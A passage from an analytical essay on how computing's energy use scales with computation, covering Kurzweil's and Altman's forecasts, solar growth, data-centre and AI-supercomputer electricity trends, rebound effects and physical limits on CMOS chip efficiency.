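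Kurzweil himself says that parallel processing will not be enough. In the long run he relies on reversible computing, in which a machine keeps its intermediate results instead of erasing them and then runs backwards to its starting state. This takes no energy in principle, but the machine still has to output its answer and correct its errors, and both steps produce heat. Kurzweil notes that if one operation in ten billion goes wrong, reversible computing can reduce energy use by a factor of ten billion but cannot eliminate it.

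The argument depends on an estimate in *Ray Kurzweil on future energy* (2005), a blog post that reprints Kurzweil's pages on powering the Singularity. He estimates that reversible logic could cut energy needs by as much as a factor of a billion, and that making components ten times smaller in each dimension could save another factor of a thousand. Together, these changes would cut the energy per operation by up to a factor of a trillion. Kurzweil expects computing to grow by even more than that, but thinks the savings will "largely offset" the growth.

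His own figures make it possible to check this. In 2005, $100 billion would have bought 100 million personal computers at $1,000 each, which together could perform about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The 2045 figure of 10³⁵ is 10¹⁸ times as much. If the energy per calculation falls by a factor of 10¹², power use still has to rise a millionfold. If the 2005 computers drew 100 watts each, they would have used 10 gigawatts in total, so those of 2045 would use 10¹⁶ watts. That is about 500 times humanity's present energy use and a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The efficiency gains offset most of the growth only on a logarithmic scale, where they cover 12 of the 18 orders of magnitude.

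The forecast could still hold after this correction if the energy savings occur. One per cent of the 30 terawatts that Kurzweil expects humanity to use in 2030 would then power 3 × 10³⁰ calculations per second, 30,000 times his estimate for all human brains. He gives no reason why a Singularity would need a billion times that estimate rather than 30,000 times.

Timing is the harder problem. A trillionfold gain in efficiency takes 40 doublings, the number Krauss thought computers would need to match the brain. For that to happen by 2045, efficiency would have had to double every year from 2005. The doublings would take until 2068 at the original pace of Koomey's law, and until 2109 at the slower pace since 2000. To meet the 2045 date, reversible computing would therefore have to deliver most of the gain in a sudden jump.

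Kurzweil's book describes a "direct proportional relationship" between the energy of an object and its potential to compute. He is explaining an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second if all the energy in its mass took part. The object contains this energy but need not use it up to compute. Lloyd's result is therefore a limit on how fast a computer can run and has little bearing on its electricity consumption, although the passage is easy to misread as an admission that energy use is linear in computation.

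### Solar power and successive technologies

Kurzweil expected world energy use to rise from 14 terawatts in 2005 to about 30 in 2030, while the price-performance of computing improved at least ten-million-fold. Capturing 0.03 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would supply all 30 terawatts. He thought nanotechnology would make solar panels so cheap that people could put them on most buildings and vehicles, and even in clothing.

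He later put dates on this. A post on the economics site Econlib (2008) quotes him as saying that solar power was doubling every two years and that ten doublings would multiply it by about 1,000, so it would meet all energy needs in 20 years. Solar Power World (2016) reported that he put solar's share at 2 per cent that year and expected full supply after six more doublings, or 12 years, which gives 2028, the same year as the earlier forecast.

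Critics object that Kurzweil switches between two trends. In Big Think's interview *Ray Kurzweil*, he moves from the falling cost per watt of solar panels to the total amount of solar power, which he says is doubling every two years as a result. According to Scientific American's *Smaller, cheaper, faster*, the price per watt of solar modules fell by about 7 per cent a year over 30 years, so it halved roughly every nine and a half years. Over 20 years, that rate cuts the price to about a quarter, while doubling every two years multiplies total solar power by about 1,000. Cheaper panels can explain only part of such growth. Much of the rest probably came from subsidies and from the tiny amount of solar power at the start, and neither can sustain the growth until solar meets 100 per cent of energy needs.

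Solar panels also cannot improve the way chips do. Engineers made transistors better by shrinking them, but a panel has to be large enough to catch the light. Kurzweil says the best cells in 2005 were 34 per cent efficient, which leaves room for fewer than two doublings. Manufacturers can still cut costs with thinner materials and better factories, but the costs of land, wiring and installation follow their own trends. The Econlib post adds that a steady two-year doubling is unlikely in any case, because growth should speed up if a solar technology works on a large scale and would slow down otherwise.

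His record on solar is better than these objections suggest. In the 2005 book he cited a company that hoped to reach 50 cents per watt by 2006, but panels still cost $3.25 around 2008, according to PV Tech's *Could Kurzweil be right about solar, the Google of energy?* At that time he predicted solar would become cheaper than coal and oil within five years. PV Tech thought he came closer on volume, since installed capacity had grown from about 16 gigawatts in 2008 to 104. In 2020 the International Energy Agency found solar cheaper than new coal or gas plants in most countries, and Colvin (2020), in *Solar power is "the new king of electricity"*, credited Kurzweil with foreseeing this. But a technology can be the cheapest choice for a new power plant long before it supplies all the world's energy.

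Kurzweil answers the general complaint that exponential trends never last by saying that he does not expect any single technology to continue for ever. Computing per dollar kept rising as electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expects three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, adds that a forecaster may extend an exponential only if the technologies needed to continue it are available and will not reach limits of their own. The 2024 book repeats the claim that the trend will outlast the transistor.

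Kurzweil's argument that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits is a good answer to anyone who thinks the end of Moore's law must end the growth of computing. But by the same rule, he has to show that each trend has a successor ready to take over. Growth in computing per dollar has continued through several changes of technology. Continuing to reduce energy per operation would need a different kind of change, to machines that erase almost no information, and the earlier changes are weak evidence that engineers can build such machines at a competitive price.

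### Which singularities need a lot of energy

Kurzweil uses "Singularity" mainly to mean accelerating change, and he told Kelly that he does not mean a point of infinity. The table lists all nine meanings from *Energy requirements of the singularity* and the energy each would need.

| Meaning of "singularity" | Energy it would need |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | More, or less if efficiency grows faster than computing |
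| Self-improving technology | Unclear |
| Intelligence explosion | Unclear |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Unclear |
| Prediction horizon | No particular amount |
| Phase transition, in which society reorganises itself, for example into a "global brain" | Possibly a large fixed amount, possibly none |
| Complexity disaster, in which growth causes crises at ever shorter intervals | Rapidly rising until the final crisis |
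| Inflexion point, halfway through civilisation's development | May coincide with a peak in energy use |
| Infinite progress | Not normally possible in a physical universe |

Only the complexity disaster clearly implies fast-growing energy use, because in models of it a society grows until it runs short of a resource, finds a way round the shortage and reaches the next one sooner. A phase transition might or might not imply such growth. Ice absorbs a fixed amount of heat as it melts, and reorganising a society might likewise require a fixed amount of energy, but some physical transitions happen gradually and absorb no such heat.

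Even unlimited energy would not allow infinite progress, because a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information and a civilisation cannot expand faster than light. Sandberg calculates that a civilisation's total information could grow at most with the fourth power of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. The only exception he mentions is a universe that collapses in a particular way, which ours does not seem to do.

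The three unclear cases matter most to people who worry about AI. Sandberg allows for a "quiet singularity" that runs on modest power, but he expects intelligent beings to use whatever resources they can reach as intensively as possible. On that view, efficiency would let a Singularity begin on little power but would not keep its energy use low afterwards.

### Energy rate density

Total energy use is not the only measure that might matter. Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist, has suggested that the complexity of a system goes with its energy rate density, the power it uses per kilogram:

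Φ = P / M

Φ is P/M, where P is power in watts and M is mass in kilograms. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so its Φ is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A 1.4-kilogram brain that uses 20 watts has a Φ of about 14. Chaisson sees a universal tendency for Φ to grow and suggests that in present technology it may be growing as fast as Moore's law.

If he is right, a Singularity would have an extremely high Φ, but it could get there by becoming lighter instead of using more power. Heat even favours small systems. Sandberg considers a sphere that cools itself by radiation. Its heat grows with its volume and its cooling only with its surface, so its radius cannot exceed

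R = 3σT⁴ / (ρΦ)

where T is the highest temperature the sphere can stand, ρ is its density and σ is a physical constant that relates temperature to radiated heat. With the density of water and a limit of 100 °C, a sphere with the brain's Φ could have a radius of about 23 centimetres. With a hundred times the brain's Φ, the limit is 2.3 millimetres. Each doubling of Φ halves the largest possible radius, which cuts the mass to an eighth and the total power to a quarter.

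Sandberg compares the result to a local detonation, a small and intense system that uses up the resources around it. One such system might use little power overall, but many could spread and together use a great deal. He also finds a reason not to raise Φ too far. Near the Landauer limit, less total power means fewer operations, so a denser machine of the largest possible size computes more slowly.

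Energy rate density is weak evidence about intelligence. An old-fashioned 60-watt light bulb that weighs 30 grams has a Φ of 2,000 watts per kilogram, over a hundred times that of the brain. The measure does establish that intense activity and high total energy consumption are separate, so a forecast of one does not imply the other.

### Altman and the price of electricity

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a 2025 essay, Altman instead predicts that the cost of intelligence "should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity" as robots and automated factories take over the building of data centres. He says the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, but doesn't explain what this includes. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would pay for about 29,000 such queries. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre could answer 70 billion queries a day, nearly nine for every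 person on Earth. In July 2025, he said that the industry was about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter" (Fortune, 2025).

The convergence follows if hardware gets cheaper faster than it gets more efficient. Suppose a company spends the same amount on hardware every year, and each dollar buys twice as much computing every 16 months, as in Kurzweil's 2024 book. If efficiency doubles only every 2.6 years, the power needed to run each year's purchases doubles every 2.7 years. Since hardware spending stays the same, electricity eventually becomes the main cost.

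Altman comes close to accepting the linear relation because his prediction has electricity as the main cost. He still allows for gains in efficiency, since he thinks AI may help discover better algorithms and new kinds of computing hardware. But he also predicts that energy, like intelligence, will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, without explaining in the essay where the energy will come from. The episode summary for the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* describes energy as the binding constraint on building chips.

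Kurzweil therefore has to show that efficiency will nearly keep pace with computing, and Altman has to show that the supply of power will make up any shortfall. For the example company with a fixed hardware budget, power has to grow about seven times as fast as the world's electricity use has grown.

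## How closely energy use has followed computation, 1946 to 2026

Over the past eighty years, energy use has mostly grown much more slowly than computation, but the gap has varied widely. Between 2010 and 2018, the electricity used by the world's data centres hardly rose, although the work they did multiplied. Since 2019, the power needed by the largest AI machines has grown nearly as fast as their speed. Efficiency improved at a broadly similar pace in both cases, and most of the difference came from how quickly companies added computing.

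### From ENIAC to the personal computer

The longest record begins in 1946 with ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. According to MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011), it could perform a few hundred calculations per second. It drew about 150 kilowatts, so if "a few hundred" means 300, each calculation took about 500 joules. At that efficiency, a personal computer of 2005, which Kurzweil credited with at least 10⁹ calculations per second, would have needed at least 500 gigawatts, more than ten times the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2024.

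Koomey and colleagues calculated each machine's efficiency by dividing the number of calculations it could do in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. They took most of the speeds from a history of computing performance by the economist William Nordhaus and used only machines whose power use had been measured. The resulting doubling time of 1.57 years is an average over several technologies. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years in the era of vacuum tubes, rose faster during the change to transistors, and then rose more slowly while computers used separate transistors instead of microchips. In personal computers it doubled every 1.52 years from 1975 to 2009. Individual machines varied widely around the trend. Between 1959 and 1961, when tube and transistor computers were both on sale, the most and least efficient machines differed about a hundredfold.

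Speed and efficiency rose together because the same changes improved both. Smaller tubes with lower currents switched faster and gave off less of the heat that made tubes fail. Shrinking the transistors in microchips also improved both speed and efficiency while Dennard scaling held.

Koomey's law describes single machines, not the total energy used by computing, but the paper has enough data for a rough estimate for personal computers. The number of PCs in use grew 52-fold between 1985 and 2008, while the power of one PC at full load stayed roughly level. Speed per machine doubled every 1.5 years, which amounts to about a 41,000-fold increase over the 23 years. If the average PC in use improved as fast as new models did, total PC computing grew about two-million-fold and its energy use 52-fold. The elasticity is then the logarithm of 52 divided by the logarithm of two million, which is 0.27.

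This elasticity is well above the 0.03 in the earlier worked example, which used Hilbert and López's estimate that world computing capacity grew by 58 per cent a year. The two sources are hard to reconcile, because a single PC gained speed at almost exactly that rate while the number of PCs also rose by about 19 per cent a year, so the capacity of all PCs must have grown faster. Differences in benchmarks and in the machines covered may explain some of the conflict. The higher elasticity is more believable for PCs, since fifty times as many machines could have used roughly the same electricity only if each had used a fiftieth as much. Laptops and sleep modes did reduce consumption, but even if energy use had grown only 20-fold, the elasticity would still be 0.2.

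### The slowdown after 2000 and the savings from idle machines

In Electronic Design, Koomey and Naffziger illustrate the slowdown in efficiency gains after 2000 by comparing ten years of growth at the old and new rates. Computers become 100 times as efficient in a decade if their efficiency doubles every year and a half, but only 16 times as efficient if it doubles every two and a half years.

The Green500 list, which ranks supercomputers by the operations per joule they achieve on a standard linear algebra test, gives a separate check. In *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025) report that the best result rose from 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023. This 14.5-fold gain is equivalent to doubling about every two and a half years, close to Koomey and Naffziger's figure. Benhari and colleagues found no significant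 improvement in the most recent lists they examined.

For ordinary computers, however, efficiency at full load is a poor guide to electricity use. Servers in a typical business ran at 5 to 15 per cent of capacity around 2010, and a lightly loaded server still draws power. Koomey and Naffziger therefore also calculated efficiency in typical use, dividing a server's peak speed by the power it draws at 10 per cent load. Between 2009 and 2016 this measure doubled every 1.7 years, a 17-fold gain, while efficiency at full load doubled every 2.9 years, a fivefold gain. The power a server drew at 10 per cent load, as a share of its full-load power, therefore fell by about two-thirds.

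Electricity use could therefore keep falling behind computation for some years after chips began to improve more slowly. But the savings from cutting idle power are limited, because idle power cannot fall below zero. Koomey and Naffziger expected full-load efficiency to become the main factor again within about a decade. They also noted that companies such as Google and Amazon, which kept their servers busier, were improving their efficiency only at about the full-load rate.

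### The plateau of 2010 to 2018

The best evidence that computing can grow with little increase in energy use comes from data centres in the 2010s. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, Masanet and colleagues (2020) attributed the slow growth in the sector's energy use to gains in efficiency. Koomey (2020), a co-author, summarised the main figures in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*. Between 2010 and 2018, electricity use rose by 6 per cent, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours, while the number of "compute instances" rose by 550 per cent.

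The elasticity is the logarithm of 205/194 divided by the logarithm of 6.5, or 0.03. The 550 per cent is the growth in compute instances, not operations. A compute instance is a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer but shares a physical server with others. The team used these because nobody counts the operations performed by all the world's servers. A virtual machine in 2018 probably did more calculations than one in 2010, since the servers were faster, so the elasticity with respect to operations may have been even lower than 0.03. The elasticity is about 0.02 with respect to either storage capacity, which grew 26-fold, or internet traffic to and from data centres, which grew 11-fold.

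Masanet and Lei (2020) explain in *How much energy do data centers really use?* that the electricity estimate is "bottom-up". It multiplies the number of servers, drives and network devices in each kind of data centre by the energy each uses, then adds cooling and other overheads. The alternative is to scale up an old total in line with traffic or investment. This is much easier, and some studies that did it concluded that data-centre energy use had doubled since 2010, but the method mostly leaves out improvements in efficiency.

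The savings came from several places:

- **Servers and storage.** The energy intensity of servers fell to a quarter of its 2010 level, and the energy that drives used per terabyte stored fell by almost nine-tenths.
- **Virtualisation.** A company that once gave each program its own server could now run several on one machine. Ten programs that each need 8 per cent of a server fit on a single one, with some room to spare, and the other nine servers can go. The average number of servers per workload fell to a fifth.
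- **Cooling and other overheads.** Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computers, fell by 25 per cent.

Many of these gains arrived together as banks, insurers and retailers closed their own computer rooms and moved the work to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which Data Center Knowledge describes in its account of the study. The gains also overlap. Multiplying the improvements in servers, virtualisation and overheads would give a 27-fold saving, but energy per compute instance fell about sixfold. This is partly because more efficient chips help a server run five times as many virtual machines, so multiplying counts some of the improvement twice.

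Data Center Dynamics reports the study's estimate for 2005 as 153 terawatt-hours, which implies that electricity use grew by nearly 5 per cent a year from then until 2010. During the plateau that followed, it grew by less than 1 per cent a year.

Estimates of the total are uncertain. *How much energy do data centers use?*, a page by a co-author of a review of 258 published estimates, describes only two research groups' global models as credible. For 2020, Masanet's model gives 196 terawatt-hours and Ralph Hintemann's gives 400. If consumption had risen from Masanet's 194 in 2010 to Hintemann's 400 by the end of the decade, the elasticity would be about 0.4 instead of 0.03. Even 0.4 is well below 1, and mixing the two models probably exaggerates the growth, because Hintemann's method would presumably give a higher figure for 2010 too. The evidence that energy use grew much less than computing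 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it stayed nearly flat.

### The largest AI machines

In AI supercomputers, by contrast, efficiency has grown much more slowly than computation. Pilz and colleagues fitted trends to 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The number of chips in these machines grew 1.6-fold a year, and so did the speed of each chip. Efficiency grew only 1.34-fold a year, so the power needed per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, rose by about 19 per cent a year (1.6 divided by 1.34).

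Comparing the first and last record-holders gives nearly the same elasticity as the 0.76 calculated earlier from the fitted trends. Summit, the fastest in January 2019, needed 13 megawatts. Colossus, which the company xAI built in Memphis, needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025 and was over 50 times as fast. Power grew 23-fold, which gives an elasticity of 0.8.

The elasticity estimate of 0.76 is not accurate to two decimal places. The uncertainty in power growth alone allows values from about 0.5 to 0.86, and using the efficiency trend instead of the power trend gives 0.68. The team estimated power use from the number and type of chips when a machine's owner had not published a figure, and the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing. A value around 0.7 is as defensible as 0.76 and matches the figure from Epoch AI's records for single data centres since 2024.

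Electricity use by the 500 fastest supercomputers, many of them scientific, has followed computation more closely than it did in the data centres of the 2010s, but less closely than at the AI giants. Benhari and colleagues find that performance on the list of these machines has doubled about every two years since 2013. Their electricity use stayed almost constant until 2018 and then rose until 2023. Rao and Chien (2025), in *Modeling the Carbon Footprint of HPC*, estimate that the carbon emissions from running the machines are growing by 10.3 per cent a year. If the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour stays the same, electricity use is growing at that rate too, and the elasticity is a little under 0.3. If grids are getting cleaner, both figures are higher.

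### Why 0.03 and 0.76 are so far apart

It is tempting to conclude from these figures that efficiency used to keep energy in check and has now stopped doing so. The growth rates do not support that. Dividing the growth identity by the growth of computation gives

elasticity = 1 − (growth of η ÷ growth of C)

so the elasticity depends as much on how quickly people add computing as on how quickly engineers improve it.

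| | Data centres worldwide, 2010–2018 | Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of computation | Compute instances | Peak FLOP/s at 16 bits |
| Growth in computation | 26% a year | 150% a year |
| Growth in computation per unit of energy | 25% a year | 34% a year |
| Growth in energy or power | 0.7% a year | 100% a year |
| Elasticity | 0.03 | 0.76 |

The efficiency of the AI supercomputers improved faster than that of the data centres. If the supercomputers' performance had grown by only 26 per cent a year, their power needs would have fallen by about 6 per cent a year. If the data centres had expanded 2.5-fold a year with their actual efficiency gains, their elasticity would have been 0.75, almost the same as that of the supercomputers.

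This comparison is only approximate, because the first column covers a whole industry, including old servers that owners switched off as they moved to the cloud, while the second covers only the largest machines. If a company replaces ten small clusters with one big one, the power of its largest machine rises sharply even if its total power does not. Tracking the largest machines therefore probably overstates how fast the power used by all AI computing has grown, though it may also overstate the growth in computation.

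The columns also differ in whether they measure work or capacity. The data-centre energy figures are the electricity used in a year, and a server that runs more programs counts as doing more work. The supercomputer figures for performance and power are both peak ratings, so a cluster that is idle half the time has the same entry as an identical one that runs constantly. Pilz and colleagues assume that large training runs use about 40 per cent of a machine's rated speed. Packing work more tightly onto existing machines saved a lot of electricity in the 2010s, but peak ratings would not reflect that kind of saving.

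The measured growth rate also depends on number precision. AI developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic during the period, and partly to 8-bit. The trend of 2.5-fold a year counts only 16-bit operations. When Pilz and colleagues use the fastest format each machine supports, they find that the leading company-owned machines improved about 3.0-fold a year. If the power of those machines also doubled each year, their elasticity would be 0.63. Whether the extra speed is real growth in computation is debatable, but developers use the shorter formats because they often work just as well.

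None of these differences is likely to close the gap. If power doubled every year, computation would have to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁰ a year to bring the AI figure down to 0.03.

### Data-centre electricity since the plateau

The electricity use of data centres has risen much faster since 2018. Masanet's estimate for that year was 205 terawatt-hours, and the International Energy Agency puts the total at 415 in 2024 and 485 in 2025. These figures imply growth of about 12 per cent a year from 2018 to 2024 and 17 per cent in 2025. World electricity use has historically grown by less than 4 per cent a year.

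The 12 per cent figure is doubtful because it combines results from two different models. A comparison of the 2024 total with Hintemann's 400 terawatt-hours for 2020 would imply almost no growth in four years, which is hard to reconcile with the building of so many AI data centres. The increase between 2024 and 2025 is better evidence because both figures come from the same agency.

According to the agency, the electricity used by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. If the energy efficiency of the AI hardware in use improves by 40 per cent a year, as Epoch AI found for leading chips, then AI computing grew 2.1-fold (1.5 times 1.4) and the elasticity was about 0.55. That is lower than for the largest machines, as one would expect if some of those machines' growth comes from concentrating computing in fewer places. The estimate is rough, since old chips stay in service and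 leading chips may improve faster than the average.

Growth after the plateau is consistent with the plateau study's prediction. Koomey reports that the team thought existing ways of saving energy could hold electricity use roughly constant for one more doubling of demand after 2018. At the previous rate of growth, that doubling would have taken until about 2021. Masanet and Lei warned in 2020 that demand, particularly from AI, could begin to grow faster than efficiency during the decade.

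Some of the older savings are also nearly exhausted, at least for the biggest operators. Google's data centres have an average PUE of 1.09, so even perfect cooling and power supply would reduce their electricity use by only about 8 per cent. Moving a bank's programs from a half-empty server room to a cloud data centre saves a lot of energy, but only once. Better chips and software still bring further savings every year. How long chips can keep improving depends on physical limits, but their efficiency was still rising in the supercomputer data up to 2025.

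### Rebound and the Gemini prompt

More efficient computers may encourage people to compute more. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. This rebound effect can cancel part of the energy saving or exceed it, as Jevons found with coal.

Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that AI is now heading for the second kind. Demand for earlier services had natural limits, they say, because people can watch only so much video and markets eventually fill up. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, have no such obvious limit because they can get better results by computing for longer, both in training and when they answer. Any efficiency gain can therefore go into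 longer reasoning. The researchers expect this even if hardware becomes ten times as efficient and software a thousand times.

The argument is right that AI differs from video streaming. A person cannot watch two hundred films a day but might well want a machine to check a design two hundred times. However, the authors do not measure the rebound, and the lack of a natural limit doesn't make demand unlimited. They also say that improvement requires exponential investment in computing. If each gain costs several times as much as the last, buyers will stop when the next one isn't worth its price.

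The strength of the rebound also depends on which cost falls. In the estimate for GPT-3 discussed earlier, energy made up 7 per cent of the cost of training. Halving the energy per operation would have cut the total cost by only 3.5 per cent, which is unlikely to make anyone double their use. A large rebound is more plausible when spending on chips falls as well. This happens when better software needs fewer operations, and so less chip time, or when new chips are cheaper per operation as well as more efficient.

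*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, one thirty-third as much as a year earlier. The earlier figure was therefore about 8 watt-hours. Unlike many outside estimates, Google's measurement includes the host computers, idle reserve machines and cooling. It excludes training, the wider internet and the user's device.

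Hardware contributed little to the 33-fold fall. The paper attributes a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier, which multiply to 32. The model improvements include smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, and designs that activate only part of the model for each prompt. Both reduce the number of operations. Much of the fall in energy per prompt therefore came from a fall in computation per prompt, as a linear relation between energy and computation would predict. The result does not show a 33-fold rise in η.

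The median can also fall much more than the average. Google's team calculates the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by that average and reports the value for the model that handles the middle prompt. The team chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort the average. That is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but total energy use depends on the average. If every prompt used 8 watt-hours in 2024, and a year later 51 per cent went to a model that used 0.24 while the rest still used 8, the median would fall 33-fold but the average would only roughly halve. Nothing in the paper suggests that the real split was this extreme, but the published figures cannot rule out a much smaller fall in the average than in the median.

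Testing for a rebound requires knowing how many prompts people sent each year, the average energy of each, and how many they would have sent if the service had not become cheaper. Elsworth and colleagues publish none of these. They mention that Google's electricity consumption kept growing between 2023 and 2024, and that its data centres deliver over six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier. If total consumption also rose over those five years, Google's computing must have grown more than sixfold. A strong rebound could explain that growth, but so could demand that would have risen anyway because the models became more useful.

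The plateau of the 2010s is ambiguous in the same way. Energy per compute instance fell about sixfold while the number of instances rose 6.5-fold. Wiesner and colleagues treat this as a period when efficiency kept energy use stable. But if cheaper computing had caused all the growth in demand, the rebound would have been slightly more than 100 per cent, and efficiency would have saved no energy. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the totals alone.

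### One slope for eighty years

ENIAC performed about 300 calculations per second on 150 kilowatts. In 2024, on Sharma's figures, the world's data centres could perform about 4.7 × 10²² operations per second on 47 gigawatts. Computation had grown by a factor of 1.6 × 10²⁰ and power by a factor of 310,000. Dividing the base-10 logarithm of the growth in power (5.5) by that of the growth in computation (20.2) gives an elasticity of 0.27 for the entire period.

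The inputs are crude because ENIAC was not the only computer in 1946, the 2024 figure omits phones and PCs, and modern AI chips use much less precise numbers. But even large errors in them would change the result little. Ten times as much power in 2024 would raise the result to 0.32, and a tenth as much computation would raise it to 0.29.

| Computing included | Period | Approximate elasticity |
|---|---|---|
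| ENIAC to the world's data centres | 1946–2024 | 0.27 |
| Personal computers at full load | 1985–2008 | 0.27 |
| Data centres worldwide | 2010–2018 | 0.03 |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 0.76 |
| AI-focused data centres | 2025 | 0.55 |

The long record is incompatible with a constant elasticity of either 0 or 1. An average of about 0.27 summarises the eighty years fairly well, but forecasters cannot rely on it for the next decade. The elasticity depends on how quickly engineers improve efficiency and how quickly buyers add computing capacity, and the pace of buying can change within a few years. In 2019, a forecaster who assumed the previous decade's elasticity would have predicted that a machine 50 times as fast as Summit would need less than 15 megawatts, but Colossus needed 300. In 2010, a forecaster who assumed an elasticity of 0.76 would have made the opposite error, predicting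 that data centres would use about 800 terawatt-hours by 2018, four times Masanet's estimate.

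## How much more computation a joule can yield

Nearly every processor on sale uses complementary metal-oxide semiconductor (CMOS) circuits, in which pairs of transistors connect each output either to the power supply or to ground. According to a 2023 estimate, CMOS chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100, though this figure could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. Much larger gains are physically possible, but they would require other kinds of hardware, and the best-studied alternative exists only in simulations and small test chips.

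### Where the energy goes in a present chip

A CMOS circuit represents a 1 by charging a wire and the transistors attached to it, and a 0 by letting the charge drain away. Thornton (2026) explains in *RENESIS* why this wastes energy. When an output starts to rise, the full supply voltage V is across the transistor that carries the charge. By the time the output has reached V, that transistor has turned ½CV² into heat, where C is the capacitance. The output now holds another ½CV², which becomes heat when the circuit dumps the charge to ground. A full cycle therefore dissipates CV². Wider transistors or slower input signals make no difference, so designers have had to reduce the capacitance or the voltage.

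Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected typical figures for the energy that modern chips use. The table gives them in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules).

| Event | Energy (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 |
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | about 150 |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Moving one bit off the chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |
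| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5,000 |

Fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 80,000 femtojoules (5,000 per bit), over 500 times as much energy as the operation that uses it. AI chips can be efficient only because their main task, matrix multiplication, uses each fetched number many times. At its full 16-bit speed, an H100 uses about 700 femtojoules per operation. If the arithmetic takes 150 of those, nearly four-fifths of the energy goes to moving numbers, control circuits and other overheads.

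Wires have come to use a larger share of a chip's switching energy as transistors have shrunk. A centimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads, which has barely changed in decades, while the total length of wire on a chip has grown to kilometres. A 2004 study found that wires already used about half of the switching energy. Ho and colleagues think they now use most of it.

Leakage ended the steady reduction of voltage around 2005, but it is a smaller problem now. If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked as much as an older flat transistor, the chip would waste 520 watts, most of its 700-watt budget. Modern transistors shut off the current much better because the gate wraps around a raised channel. With the leakage that Ho and colleagues cite for such transistors in a roughly 10-nanometre process, the chip would waste about a hundredth of a watt. Real chips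 probably leak more, because designers use leakier transistors where they need speed.

Whole machines use far more energy than their gates alone. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, takes 0.65 femtojoules as the energy needed to switch one high-performance gate in 2023. The supercomputer El Capitan drew 29.7 megawatts while performing 1.81 × 10¹⁸ 64-bit operations per second, or about 16,000 femtojoules per operation. One operation therefore used as much energy as about 25,000 gate switches.

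### A ceiling for ordinary chips

Ho and colleagues, who did their work at Epoch AI, estimated how efficient a CMOS processor could become if engineers optimised it for nothing else. They add the cost of switching transistors to the cost of charging wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Q is the energy of one transistor switch and N is the number of switches per operation. In the second term, c is the capacitance of a metre of wire and L is the length of wire that each switch charges. N has the same range in both terms, on the assumption that there is at least one charged wire per switch.

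| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Earlier estimates of the least energy for a reliable switch |
| Switches per 4-bit operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 | A very lean multiplier, up to one with heavy overheads |
| Wire capacitance (c) | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre | A tenfold improvement, down to none |
| Wire per switch (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the expected spacing of transistor gates |
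| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 volts today |

The lower value of N comes from a design for multiplying two 4-bit whole numbers. It needs 368 transistors, which Ho and colleagues round down to 300 to allow for better layouts. Only about a tenth of them switch each cycle. Real chips have much more circuitry. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs each clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve that purpose, that third is still ten times what a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

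In theory a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts. But at that voltage a transistor that is on carries only about four times as much current as one that is off, so the circuit would make constant mistakes. Ho and colleagues therefore set their lower limit at 100 millivolts.

They repeatedly drew random values for the inputs and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way. The published intermediate range for wires alone, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, is wrong. The inputs give that range if V is not squared, and 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ if it is. A rough recalculation with V squared gives an overall mean near 5 × 10¹⁵, so the mistake does not seem to affect the main estimate.

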